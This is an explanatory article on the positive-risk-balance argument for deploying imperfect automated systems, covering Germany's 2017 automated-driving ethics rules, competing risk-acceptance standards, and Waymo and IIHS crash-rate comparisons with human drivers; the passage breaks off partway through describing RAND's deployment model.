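# Positive risk balance as a justification for deploying imperfect AI systems

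## What a positive risk balance is and how the argument runs

A system has a positive risk balance when it is expected to cause less harm than the human activity it replaces. The term comes from the 2017 German ethical rules for automated driving. Carmakers, engineers and regulators have since used it to work out when a machine that still makes dangerous mistakes may go into service. People now use the same reasoning to argue for releasing medical AI and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf), and for building general AI sooner.

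Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year. An automated system takes over all the driving, covers the same distance, and 50 people a year die. Those 50 may include people who would have lived if humans had kept driving. The system does not drink or fall asleep, but it may misread a scene that any sober driver would understand, so it could prevent 90 of the old deaths and cause 40 new ones. We can't tell from the yearly total how many deaths are new, because it would also be 50 if the system prevented 50 deaths and caused none, or prevented all 100 and caused 50.

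The human drivers in this example are the baseline, the alternative to which we compare the system. The 50 remaining deaths are residual harm, the harm the system still causes even though it does better than the baseline. Net harm is the total harm to everyone affected with the system minus the total without it, which here is 50 minus 100, or minus 50 deaths a year. A different baseline can change the result, since average drivers and careful, sober ones have very different records.

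The definition refers to expected harm because the decision to deploy has to be made before any deaths occur. In practice, people usually state the balance as a comparison of fatality rates. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage, and warns against using a generic national fatality rate for a car that drives only in certain places. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a procedure for estimating the balance. For each kind of traffic scenario, the assessor multiplies the probability of a crash by its consequences and by exposure, meaning how often the scenario occurs, then adds the results for all scenarios in which the vehicle is meant to operate. The balance is positive if this sum is lower than the sum for a state-of-the-art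 human-driven vehicle.

### The German rules of 2017

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met in Berlin on 30 September 2016, under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The federal transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's twenty rules the following June in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The commission concentrated on vehicles that can do all of the driving, either within defined conditions or everywhere. No such vehicle was commercially available at the time.

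In rule 2 the commission put the protection of individuals above all other considerations of utility and made the complete prevention of harm the long-term aim. It said that licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they promise at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a condition it called a positive balance of risks. Under rule 3, the state is responsible for licensing and monitoring, and technologically unavoidable residual risks "do not militate against" introducing automated driving if the balance is fundamentally positive.

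Rule 2 is a necessary condition. Its German wording, which the federal government sent to parliament with its plan for acting on the rules (Bundesregierung, 2017), is "nur vertretbar, wenn" (justifiable only if). A system that fails the comparison cannot be licensed, but one that passes must still meet other conditions. Rule 3 goes a little further, because it rules out the objection that a machine must never cause a death. But it covers only unavoidable risks, so a good overall record would not excuse a death that available engineering could have prevented.

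The other conditions are in the same document. Rule 5 calls for using the full range of technical options to avoid accidents, including limits on where the vehicles may drive. Under rule 9, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission also accepted automated driving only to the extent that conceivable attacks on the vehicles' software would not lastingly shatter public confidence in road transport.

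The public received a stronger claim than the commission made. iMOVE's *Germany releases report on the ethics of automated and connected driving*, from an Australian transport research centre, lists the key findings as the German government released them. The first is that automated driving is "an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers". Traffic Technology Today has "ethically necessary" in the same place. The commission's own text contains no such sentence. The closest is in rule 6, where the commission wrote that introducing more highly automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if this can unlock existing potential for limiting damage. In its summary for parliament, the German government (Bundesregierung) kept the cautious wording, writing that licensing is ethically justifiable with regard to safety, human dignity, freedom of decision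 and control over data, and *can* be ethically required.

So the public summary changed "only if" to "if" and turned a permission into a duty. Industry debate has largely followed the summary. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that people in the industry typically single out the positive risk balance from the commission's proposals, and often assume that a car that achieves it is also free of unreasonable risk.

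### The argument in five premises

To get from "this system does less harm than people do" to "release it", one needs more than the comparison. Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. The system causes less harm per unit of activity than the baseline.
2. The system replaces human activity and does not merely add to it.
3. Harms to different people may be summed.
4. Harm that a delay allows counts like harm that the system causes.
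5. Deploying now forecloses no better option.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and together they imply that total harm falls. How far premise 1 can carry the argument depends on how true premise 2 is. Let humans cause harm at a rate of *h* per mile and the system at a rate of *s*. Let *E* be the miles the system takes over from humans, and *I* the induced use, the miles people travel only because the system exists. Then

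net harm = *s*(*E* + *I*) − *hE*

and this is below zero only if *I*/*E* is smaller than *h*/*s* − 1. A system that halves the rate of harm can therefore generate almost as much new driving as it replaces before the benefit is gone. With a rate only 10% lower than the human one, about 11% of extra driving is enough to wipe out the gain.

Extra driving is likely to be part of the purpose of automated cars. The BMVI commission named mobility for people who cannot drive among their attractions, and many of those trips replace no human driving. The trips are valuable to the people who make them, but in a risk balance they count only as added exposure. Anyone who wants to include that value has to argue from benefits more generally instead of comparing harms, and that argument needs its own defence.

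Premise 3 treats individual deaths as a total that can rise or fall. The commission was more cautious about this than most people who cite it. Its members thought that programming cars in advance to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but was in their interest too, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. They refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. They classed any killing of a person by an autonomous vehicle as wrong, and they could not agree on cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger.

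On that reasoning, a lower total is acceptable when everyone's risk falls. If the 40 new victims in the imaginary region come from the population at random, every resident is more likely to survive the year than before. If most of them are cyclists, the total still drops by 50, but cyclists may be worse off, and the vaccination comparison no longer fits. The main dispute about premise 3 is whether a lower total can justify shifting risk onto one group in this way.

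If a regulator in the imaginary region holds the system back for a year, 50 more people die, and under premise 4 the regulator must give those deaths the same weight as deaths the system causes. Many people think causing a death is morally different from failing to prevent one. For them, a licence that leads to 40 new deaths needs a stronger defence than a refusal that fails to prevent 90 others. The commission did not settle the matter, but its discussion of airbags is relevant. Its members wrote that a death from an airbag that inflates improperly "remains a wrong", but that the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. In this account, the manufacturer avoids liability because of the care it took, and the lives that airbags save do not cancel the wrong.

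The alternatives in premise 5 include more than the status quo. The developer could run the same system only on roads where it performs best, or work on it for another year, or carmakers could fit part of the technology to ordinary cars as an aid to the driver. Suppose such an aid would prevent 60 of the region's 100 deaths with no new victims. Full automation, at 50 deaths a year, would still have a positive risk balance against today's drivers, but 10 more people would die each year than with the aid. A positive balance shows only that the system is safer than its baseline, so the result depends heavily on who picks the baseline and what they leave out. The commission also worried that people lose the ability to drive once they stop practising, which could make it harder to return to human driving after deployment.

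### Permissible and obligatory

The argument can end in two conclusions, and people easily shift from one to the other. One is that deployment is permissible, so a regulator may license the system and a company may sell it. The other is that deployment is obligatory, so a regulator who refuses does wrong. An expert comment in Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren*, made when the commission first met, treats these as separate thresholds. The commenter thought dilemma situations were so rare that they matter less than the level of technical safety at which automated driving should be allowed, "or even prescribed". The commenter also expected automated cars, like airbags, to save many lives and occasionally cause a tragic accident.

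Permission to deploy needs less support than an obligation to deploy. Under the airbag reasoning, deployment is permissible without premise 4 if the maker took every reasonable precaution, the product lowers the risk, and the law tolerates the remaining risk. An obligation depends heavily on premises 4 and 5. If allowing a death is less bad than causing one, a cautious regulator has some defence, and if a safer option is available, nobody has a duty to take the less safe one.

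A state might have a duty to allow automated cars on the road without any driver having a duty to use one. The BMVI commission held that people are free not to use a technology, that autonomy includes making objectively unreasonable decisions, and that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify making automated driving compulsory. "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," it wrote. The Bundesregierung likewise stated in its plan that nobody may be forced to use automated driving systems. These passages are hard to reconcile with the public summary's "ethical imperative" unless that imperative applies to governments and manufacturers but not to drivers.

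### Other rules for accepting risk

Engineers had rules for deciding when a risk is acceptable long before automated cars. The one most similar to positive risk balance comes from French railways and is called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing or previous one. For the first driverless car, the two rules are nearly the same, because the existing system is a human driver. They differ from the second generation onward. Under GAMAB, each new model has to match the previous one, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A fixed human baseline would let a manufacturer sell a model that is less safe than its predecessor, as long as it is still safer than human drivers.

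A second tradition asks for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It judges a system against what its maker could have done. A car that halves deaths fails this test if the manufacturer left out a cheap sensor that would have prevented ten more. In drafting the EU's AI Act, the European Commission proposed that providers reduce risks as far as possible, while Parliament wanted a test of reasonableness that also weighs the burden of precautions. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes the purpose of such a test as avoiding an obvious disproportion, in either direction, between the risk and the effort spent on managing it. The German rules contain both ideas, with the positive balance in rule 2 and a call in rule 5 for technology that prevents accidents "wherever this is practically possible". People who quote only rule 2 omit the part of the standard that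 still requires improvement once a system is safer than human drivers.

Drug regulators weigh a medicine's favourable effects against its unfavourable ones, a process closer to structured judgement than to calculating a single number. A project funded by the European Medicines Agency divided this process into eight steps, called PrOACT-URL: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. Automotive engineers have adapted it to automated driving, arguing that both industries must decide with little data and keep monitoring the product after launch. The manufacturer works through the first six steps, reporting the uncertainty at each one. It has to show that the system performs more safely than a human driver and that the risks it avoids exceed the risks it creates. The approving authority then considers how much risk to tolerate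 and whether its decision would set a precedent. The adapted version adds a feedback loop, so the assessment can be reopened based on what the manufacturer observes on the road. The analogy is imperfect because a patient takes a drug for her own benefit, whereas a pedestrian has no say in which cars drive past.

The dominant rule for automated vehicles is absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo (2025), the operator of a driverless taxi service, calls the current definition of safety across industry and regulation. This rule allows some risk to remain. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) argues that developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and that a regulation that required absolute safety could keep the technology off the road altogether. Favaro et al. (2025), drawing on Waymo's experience, treat the decision to release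 a system as a risk assessment, in which reviewers evaluate the residual risk of the new deployment against a set of criteria. A positive risk balance can be one of those criteria, as in *Risk Management Core* (2023), where an assessor may apply several acceptance criteria at once and must reduce the risk further if the system violates them.

A system can be safe on average and still handle particular situations badly. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* cites driverless cars that blocked fire trucks, passed stopped school buses or drove against the direction of traffic, and counts these as safety incidents even where nobody was hurt. Cars that do these things could still have a favourable fatality rate. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, takes enforcement action when a vehicle breaches a standard or has a defect that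 poses an unreasonable risk. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, its decisions have not historically considered the net balance of risk for the whole vehicle. Under that approach, a manufacturer could not defend faulty steering by pointing to excellent brakes.

International standards have taken up both the positive risk balance and the avoidance of unreasonable risk. ISO, the international standards body, issued a technical report on the safety of automated driving, ISO/TR 4804, in 2020 and then began work on a successor, ISO/TS 5083. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes the successor, which was then still a draft, and explains that a positive balance means the system statistically outperforms human drivers. The draft keeps definitions of both ideas, and one of its aims is to build the German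 commission's recommendations into the safety case, the structured argument and evidence a manufacturer uses to argue that its product is safe. A positive balance is therefore only part of the safety argument in these standards, as it was in the commission's twenty rules of 2017.

Other drafters were less sure about requiring a positive risk balance. Workshop slides from SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, list requirements for automated vehicles. Freedom from unreasonable risk and the avoidance of foreseeable, preventable accidents are in plain text. The requirement for "a neutral or positive risk balance", which a system could meet by merely equalling a human driver, is in square brackets, with a question below it about how it would be assessed.

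## Comparing an AI system's harm with human harm

Driving has better data for this comparison than any other use of AI. US states have counted crashes and miles for decades, and since 2021 companies that run automated vehicles have had to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But whether an automated vehicle does less harm than human drivers still depends on which drivers it is compared with, how deaths are weighed against minor injuries, and how much extra driving the new system adds.

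### Which human driver

The usual baseline is the average driver in the same area, counting people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is suited to estimating how a city's crash totals will change when robotaxis take over some of the driving, and Waymo defends it as a comparison with the status quo. This baseline is also the easiest to calculate, because police records and mileage estimates cover all drivers together.

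Sober drivers are a harder standard to meet than average drivers. According to National Safety Council figures in Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026), 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Nobody counts the miles these drivers cover, but if we assume they account for 2% of the total, the death rate for the rest of the driving is about 29% below the average. A system with a death rate 20% below the average would then be more dangerous than human driving without alcohol. This comparison is slightly biased against the system, because it removes every crash in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, while a robotaxi, like a sober human, still shares the road with drunk drivers.

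The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated vehicles with a "careful and competent" human driver, who is attentive and skilled as well as sober. This is a standard of conduct, not a group of people, so no agency has a crash rate for it. Waymo's engineers test how well their software avoids collisions by comparing it with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict ahead. They can't easily work out this driver's crashes per mile either, because real people are attentive only some of the time and nobody records which miles those are.

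One can also compare the system with a human driving an equally modern car. Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that people driving the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Waymo's cars still do far better than this stricter baseline, but a system with only 15% fewer claims than human drivers overall would do worse than people in the newer cars.

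The type of road can affect the fatality rate more than the driver or the car does, so whether an automated system appears safer than human drivers can depend on which roads the human figure comes from. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) give the example of Pennsylvania, where the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road, highways outside the Interstate system, is about five times the rate on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Suppose the rate is 1 on the Turnpike, 5 on the dangerous highways and 3 on average across the state. An automated truck that stays on the Turnpike and has a rate of 2 is a third below the state average, but it causes twice as many deaths per mile as the human drivers around it. On the dangerous highways, a system with a rate of 4 looks worse than the average driver but is 20% safer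 than the drivers it replaces.

The baseline also changes over time. Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026) gives NHTSA's figures of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. A system 10% safer than the average driver of 2024 would have been less than 3% safer than the average driver of 2025, even if its own performance had not changed. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) reports a further decline, from 1.05 in the first half of 2025 to 1.02 in the first half of 2026.

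### Risk subsidy

A system can pass the comparison because of equipment unrelated to the automation. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars with a fatality rate 10% below the human one, after adjusting for roads and drivers but not for equipment. Every automated car has automatic emergency braking, and many of the older human-driven cars don't. In their example, the braking accounts for the entire improvement, and the automated car is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving.

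They call this a risk subsidy, when a safety gain from one feature hides added harm from another feature of the same system. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 fatal crashes in the ordinary fleet and 80 in cars with emergency braking, while the computer driver in those cars has 90. The risk balance is positive because the computer driver has 10 fewer fatal crashes than the ordinary fleet, but switching it off and letting people drive those cars would prevent 10 more.

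There is some evidence that a car's other safety technology can mask harm from its driving automation. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall of early adopters of a driving automation feature, which found an adjusted crash rate about 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. The cars still compared well with the US fleet, because most of that fleet lacked their other safety technology. Comparing crash rates with the feature on and off in the same model of car would separate the effect of the automation from that of the other technology, provided the roads and conditions match.

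That test is hard to run on a robotaxi, which has no human driver to switch back to. But one can estimate how much of a safety margin might come from automatic emergency braking. Waymo estimates that such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and says these are about a quarter of all crashes. Braking would therefore prevent about one crash in eight. That is enough to explain all of a 10% margin, but only a small part of the margins that researchers have measured for Waymo.

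### Adding up the harm

Crashes range from scratched paint to deaths, so a single balance needs weights. Let *k* stand for a level of severity and *w*ₖ for the weight one gives a crash at that level. With *s* and *h* again as the system's and the humans' rates, now taken separately for each level, and *E* as the miles the system takes over,

net harm = Σₖ *w*ₖ (*s*ₖ − *h*ₖ) *E*

The sum runs over all levels of severity and for now leaves out induced use.

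Waymo's published totals can serve as an example. Up to June 2026 the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 841 include the 55, so there were about 786 fewer crashes with lesser injuries. If a serious crash counts ten times as much as a lesser one, the sum is −786 − 550, or −1,336, measured in lesser injury crashes. (The subtraction is approximate, because Waymo corrects the human total for unreported injuries but does not correct the serious ones.)

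The factor of ten is a value judgement, and someone else might choose fifty. The choice doesn't affect whether the balance is positive if the system has a lower rate of harm than humans at every level of severity, because every term in the sum is then negative. The weights can change the result when the system is better at one level and worse at another. For example, a system might prevent 100 minor injury crashes but add 2 fatal ones. If a fatal crash counts as 10 minor ones, the net harm is −80, but if it counts as 100, the net harm is +100. Anyone who claims a positive balance therefore needs either a lower rate at every level, including deaths, or an argument for particular weights.

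The units also have to match. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each crash its own vehicles are in, which corresponds to the second figure. Comparing that count with 1.9 would make the fleet look about 70% worse than it is. Neither figure measures how many people get hurt. NHTSA's reports on automated vehicles record only the worst injury in a crash, so a crash that injures four people counts the same as one that injures one person.

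### What the crash data show

The most detailed outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 company reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car.

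That left 736 crashes, most of them very minor. Companies had to report scrapes that few people would report, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human driver. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and federal mileage estimates. They left out freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

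Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but its cars had only two crashes there in 0.56 million miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the local human rate. Those are too few crashes to show much about whether Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin.

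Waymo's own data cover far more driving: 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company compares crashes on surface streets only, using its reports to NHTSA for its own crashes and state police records for those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers on the first 56.7 million miles, describes the method. Anyone can download the current data.

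| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, with injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, with injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo, airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The 95% reduction is based on 3 Waymo crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could easily have made the count one or seven. A standard statistical interval puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement over average human driving.

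Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and the IIHS study only partly solves this problem, because its researchers did their own analysis but used Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Waymo replies that federal law requires it to report these crashes and that NHTSA can investigate discrepancies. The study is also a preprint funded by IIHS itself, and its coding is subjective, often based on descriptions that companies had partly blacked out. When the researchers were unsure, they counted every "maybe" as a crash that a person would have reported, which worked against Waymo.

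About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. An empty car has fewer people to injure, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no more safely. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

The choice of human baseline makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half. Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo used county data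 and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Waymo's method better matches the roads its cars use, but the company chose the method and benefits from it. Waymo has 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco on the IIHS baseline, compared with 90% fewer on its own. If the margin had been smaller, the choice of baseline would have determined whether Waymo came out ahead.

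These results cover only one company, Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ended its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS test, but the researchers could not calculate a rate because Cruise didn't publish its mileage in the way Waymo does. Companies with good safety records have more reason to publish their mileage, so the public evidence may well make the industry look safer than it is. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the federal data system was too weak to monitor a large expansion.

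### Why deaths are harder to judge

Deaths carry the most weight in any balance of harm, but they are the rarest outcome. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about 3 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The IIHS data match Waymo's locations and road types more closely. In Waymo's cities, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about 6 drivers would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

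Whether a low death count shows that Waymo's cars are safer depends on how many deaths would be expected at the human rate. If the expected number is 3, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of at most one. If it is 6, a count of zero or one would be fairly convincing, because a fleet at the human level would do that well less than 2% of the time. Three fatal crashes would not be convincing, since the chance of three or fewer is then about 15%. No plausible count over this distance could distinguish a fleet that is 20% safer than humans from one that is no safer.

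Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most 3 of the crashes it has classified there were fatal, though it marks a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time. When robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, Koopman and Widen thought it might take a hundred times as much driving to learn anything meaningful about deaths. Waymo has now driven roughly that far, but the evidence on deaths is still limited.

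Less severe crashes provide only an uncertain estimate of the missing death rate. If serious injuries are down by 95%, deaths are probably down as well, since many of the same collisions cause both. But the ratio of deaths to injuries comes from human driving, and a machine may fail in other ways. Koopman and Widen warn in particular that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across the fleet, a risk that an estimate based on independent, everyday collisions would not include.

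Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the deaths that automation could prevent, but not about new deaths it might cause, because every simulated crash began with a human mistake.

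### Involvement and fault

The rates so far count every crash involving a Waymo, regardless of fault, which many people consider unfair to the machine. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment. It found that another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone drove into the Waymo from another direction in 24. In 2 crashes nothing touched the Waymo, and the remaining 4 were mixed or unclear. In one of the rear-end crashes, a motorcyclist hit the Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died.

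Waymo's advantage over human drivers would be larger if only at-fault crashes were counted. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly in 5 more, or at most 0.2 per million miles. They did not estimate a matching figure for humans, but a typical crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If one driver is mainly responsible for each crash, human drivers would be at fault in about 2.3 crashes per million miles. On this rough estimate, Waymo's at-fault crash rate is about 90% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of involvement in crashes is 68% lower.

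For a risk balance, it is still better to start by counting every crash a system is involved in, rather than only those it is legally blamed for. An injury adds to the total harm regardless of who is liable, and a car that brakes for no good reason may contribute to a crash that the law blames on the driver behind. IIHS found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than humans did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Some of the crashes in which Waymos were hit from behind may involve stops that a human would not have made.

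Counting every crash an AI system is involved in can also mislead, because it can overstate or understate the harm the system causes. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian pushing a cart in July 2026, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo's method counts the worst injury anywhere in a crash sequence, so a crash like this one counts against the company even though the other car hit the pedestrian before it reached the Waymo.

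In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got around it safely, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle touched the Waymo. When the company compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles as part of a crash. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it excludes a kind of harm that cautious machines may cause more often than people do.

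The ideal measure would be the number of crashes that would not have happened if a human had driven instead. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they have to count either the crashes the system was involved in, which include some harm it did not cause, or the crashes in which it was at fault, which leave out some harm it did cause. Waymo does better than human drivers on both measures, but a system with a smaller advantage could easily do better on one and worse on the other.

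### Extra driving

Extra driving can quickly cancel a small safety gain, but Waymo's gains are much larger. With 68% fewer crashes per mile, Waymo could drive about 3 miles for every human mile it replaces before total crashes rose. If more than 68% of its miles are induced use rather than replacements for human driving, the fleet adds crashes to the city even though each of its miles is safer. The limit for serious injuries is much looser. On Waymo's figures, it would take about 19 robotaxi miles per replaced human mile to cancel the gain.

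Waymo gives a different threshold, arguing that with crash reductions of more than 80%, total mileage would have to grow by over 80% before crashes increased, which it calls unrealistic. The arithmetic is wrong and understates Waymo's case. If robotaxis with an 80% lower crash rate took over all driving, mileage would have to grow to five times its old level before crashes returned to their old number. Growth of 80% would be enough only if the extra miles were as dangerous as human driving.

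Empty trips are the more realistic concern. A robotaxi has to reach its passenger and later drive to a depot to charge. Suppose a 5-mile ride requires another 3 miles without a passenger. If the passenger would otherwise have driven a private car, 8 robotaxi miles replace 5 human-driven miles, and a 68% reduction per mile becomes a 49% reduction per trip. If the passenger would have taken a human-driven taxi, the empty miles largely cancel out, because taxis also drive empty. Passengers who would have walked or taken a train replace no driving, so their rides count as induced miles.

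Crash reports do not record what a passenger would have done otherwise, so there is little evidence on this point. Waymo compares its service to human ride-hailing and points to studies in which shared automated vehicles greatly reduce total mileage. Teoh and colleagues more cautiously write that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the population-level benefit if they increase traffic. At Waymo's current safety margins, a reversal would take a great deal of new driving, but a smaller loss of benefit seems quite likely if rides become cheap.

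### Deciding before the data exist

All of this evidence came after deployment. Waymo drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public there. That distance was too short for crash statistics to show a positive risk balance. Koopman and Wagner describe the problem as circular in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Only large-scale operation can remove the uncertainty about safety, but a developer who needs near certainty before deployment can never begin.

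More testing has limited benefits. The two engineers imagine a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data, runs 10 billion miles of simulation based on it, and tests the car for 10 million miles on real roads. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the road data. If there are 50 different hazards this rare, about 18 will be missing, and the fleet would meet one of them roughly every 5 million miles. Not all would be deadly, but the simulation can't be relied on to cover them because nobody knew to include them.

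A proposal called a positive trust balance is to accept lower confidence in safety at launch in return for a binding effort to raise that confidence afterwards. The developer must still *expect* acceptable safety, based on as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is practicable. It must also show sound engineering, for example by following established safety standards for conventional software and by never training a machine learning system on the data meant for checking its safety.

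After launch, the developer monitors near misses and other warning signs and fixes their causes without waiting for people to die. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. The paper also requires a strong safety culture, which it argues rules out launching with a low standard and counting on updates to fix the bugs later.

A small pilot limits the harm an unsafe system can do, but may not reveal that the system is unsafe. Suppose a new system causes twice as many injury crashes as human drivers do. At the average human rate in Waymo's data, a pilot of one million miles would result in 7 or 8 injury crashes instead of about 4. That is about 4 additional crashes, and the difference could be due to chance. After 10 million miles there would be about 75 injury crashes instead of 38, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but by then the system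 would have caused about 37 crashes that human drivers would have avoided. Monitoring near misses could reveal the problem sooner, if near misses predict crashes for that system.

This seems a reasonable way to start a pilot, but it requires outsiders to trust the developer's account of its own testing, culture and incidents. That can fail, as it did with Cruise. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. NHTSA later announced a consent order because the company had not fully reported the crash. Feedback can replace evidence at launch only if the people who decide whether the cars stay on the road receive all of it.

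Software updates also make the comparison uncertain again, since older versions drove some of the miles behind a good record. Waymo pools all its releases when it compares itself with humans, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each one. It uses internal approval criteria to judge whether a new release is safe. Koopman and Wagner think repeating full-scale road testing before every update would probably be unaffordable, so developers will keep approving updates with incomplete data, even for a fleet that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles.

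## How much better than humans is enough, and what waiting costs

Regulators with incomplete crash data must still choose a margin, meaning how far below the human rate of harm a system's rate must be before they allow it on the road. The simplest answer is that any margin is enough. If an automated car kills fewer people per mile than the driver it replaces, holding it back until it is safer keeps the more dangerous driver at the wheel for longer. Mark Rosekind made this case in 2016, when he ran NHTSA. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), he told a symposium that 35,200 people had died on US roads the year before, and asked how many more lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars.

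### The RAND model

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, tried to quantify the loss from waiting. They compared a policy that lets the public buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model estimates road deaths each year in a future with automated cars and in one without. It does not forecast how fast the cars will spread or improve. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, leave those assumptions to the user, along with the growth of travel, the future safety of ordinary cars, the extra travel that automated cars cause, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. In simplified form, with *s* and *h* again as the system's and the humans' death rates per mile,

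deaths per year = *M* × (*as* + (1 − *a*)*h*)

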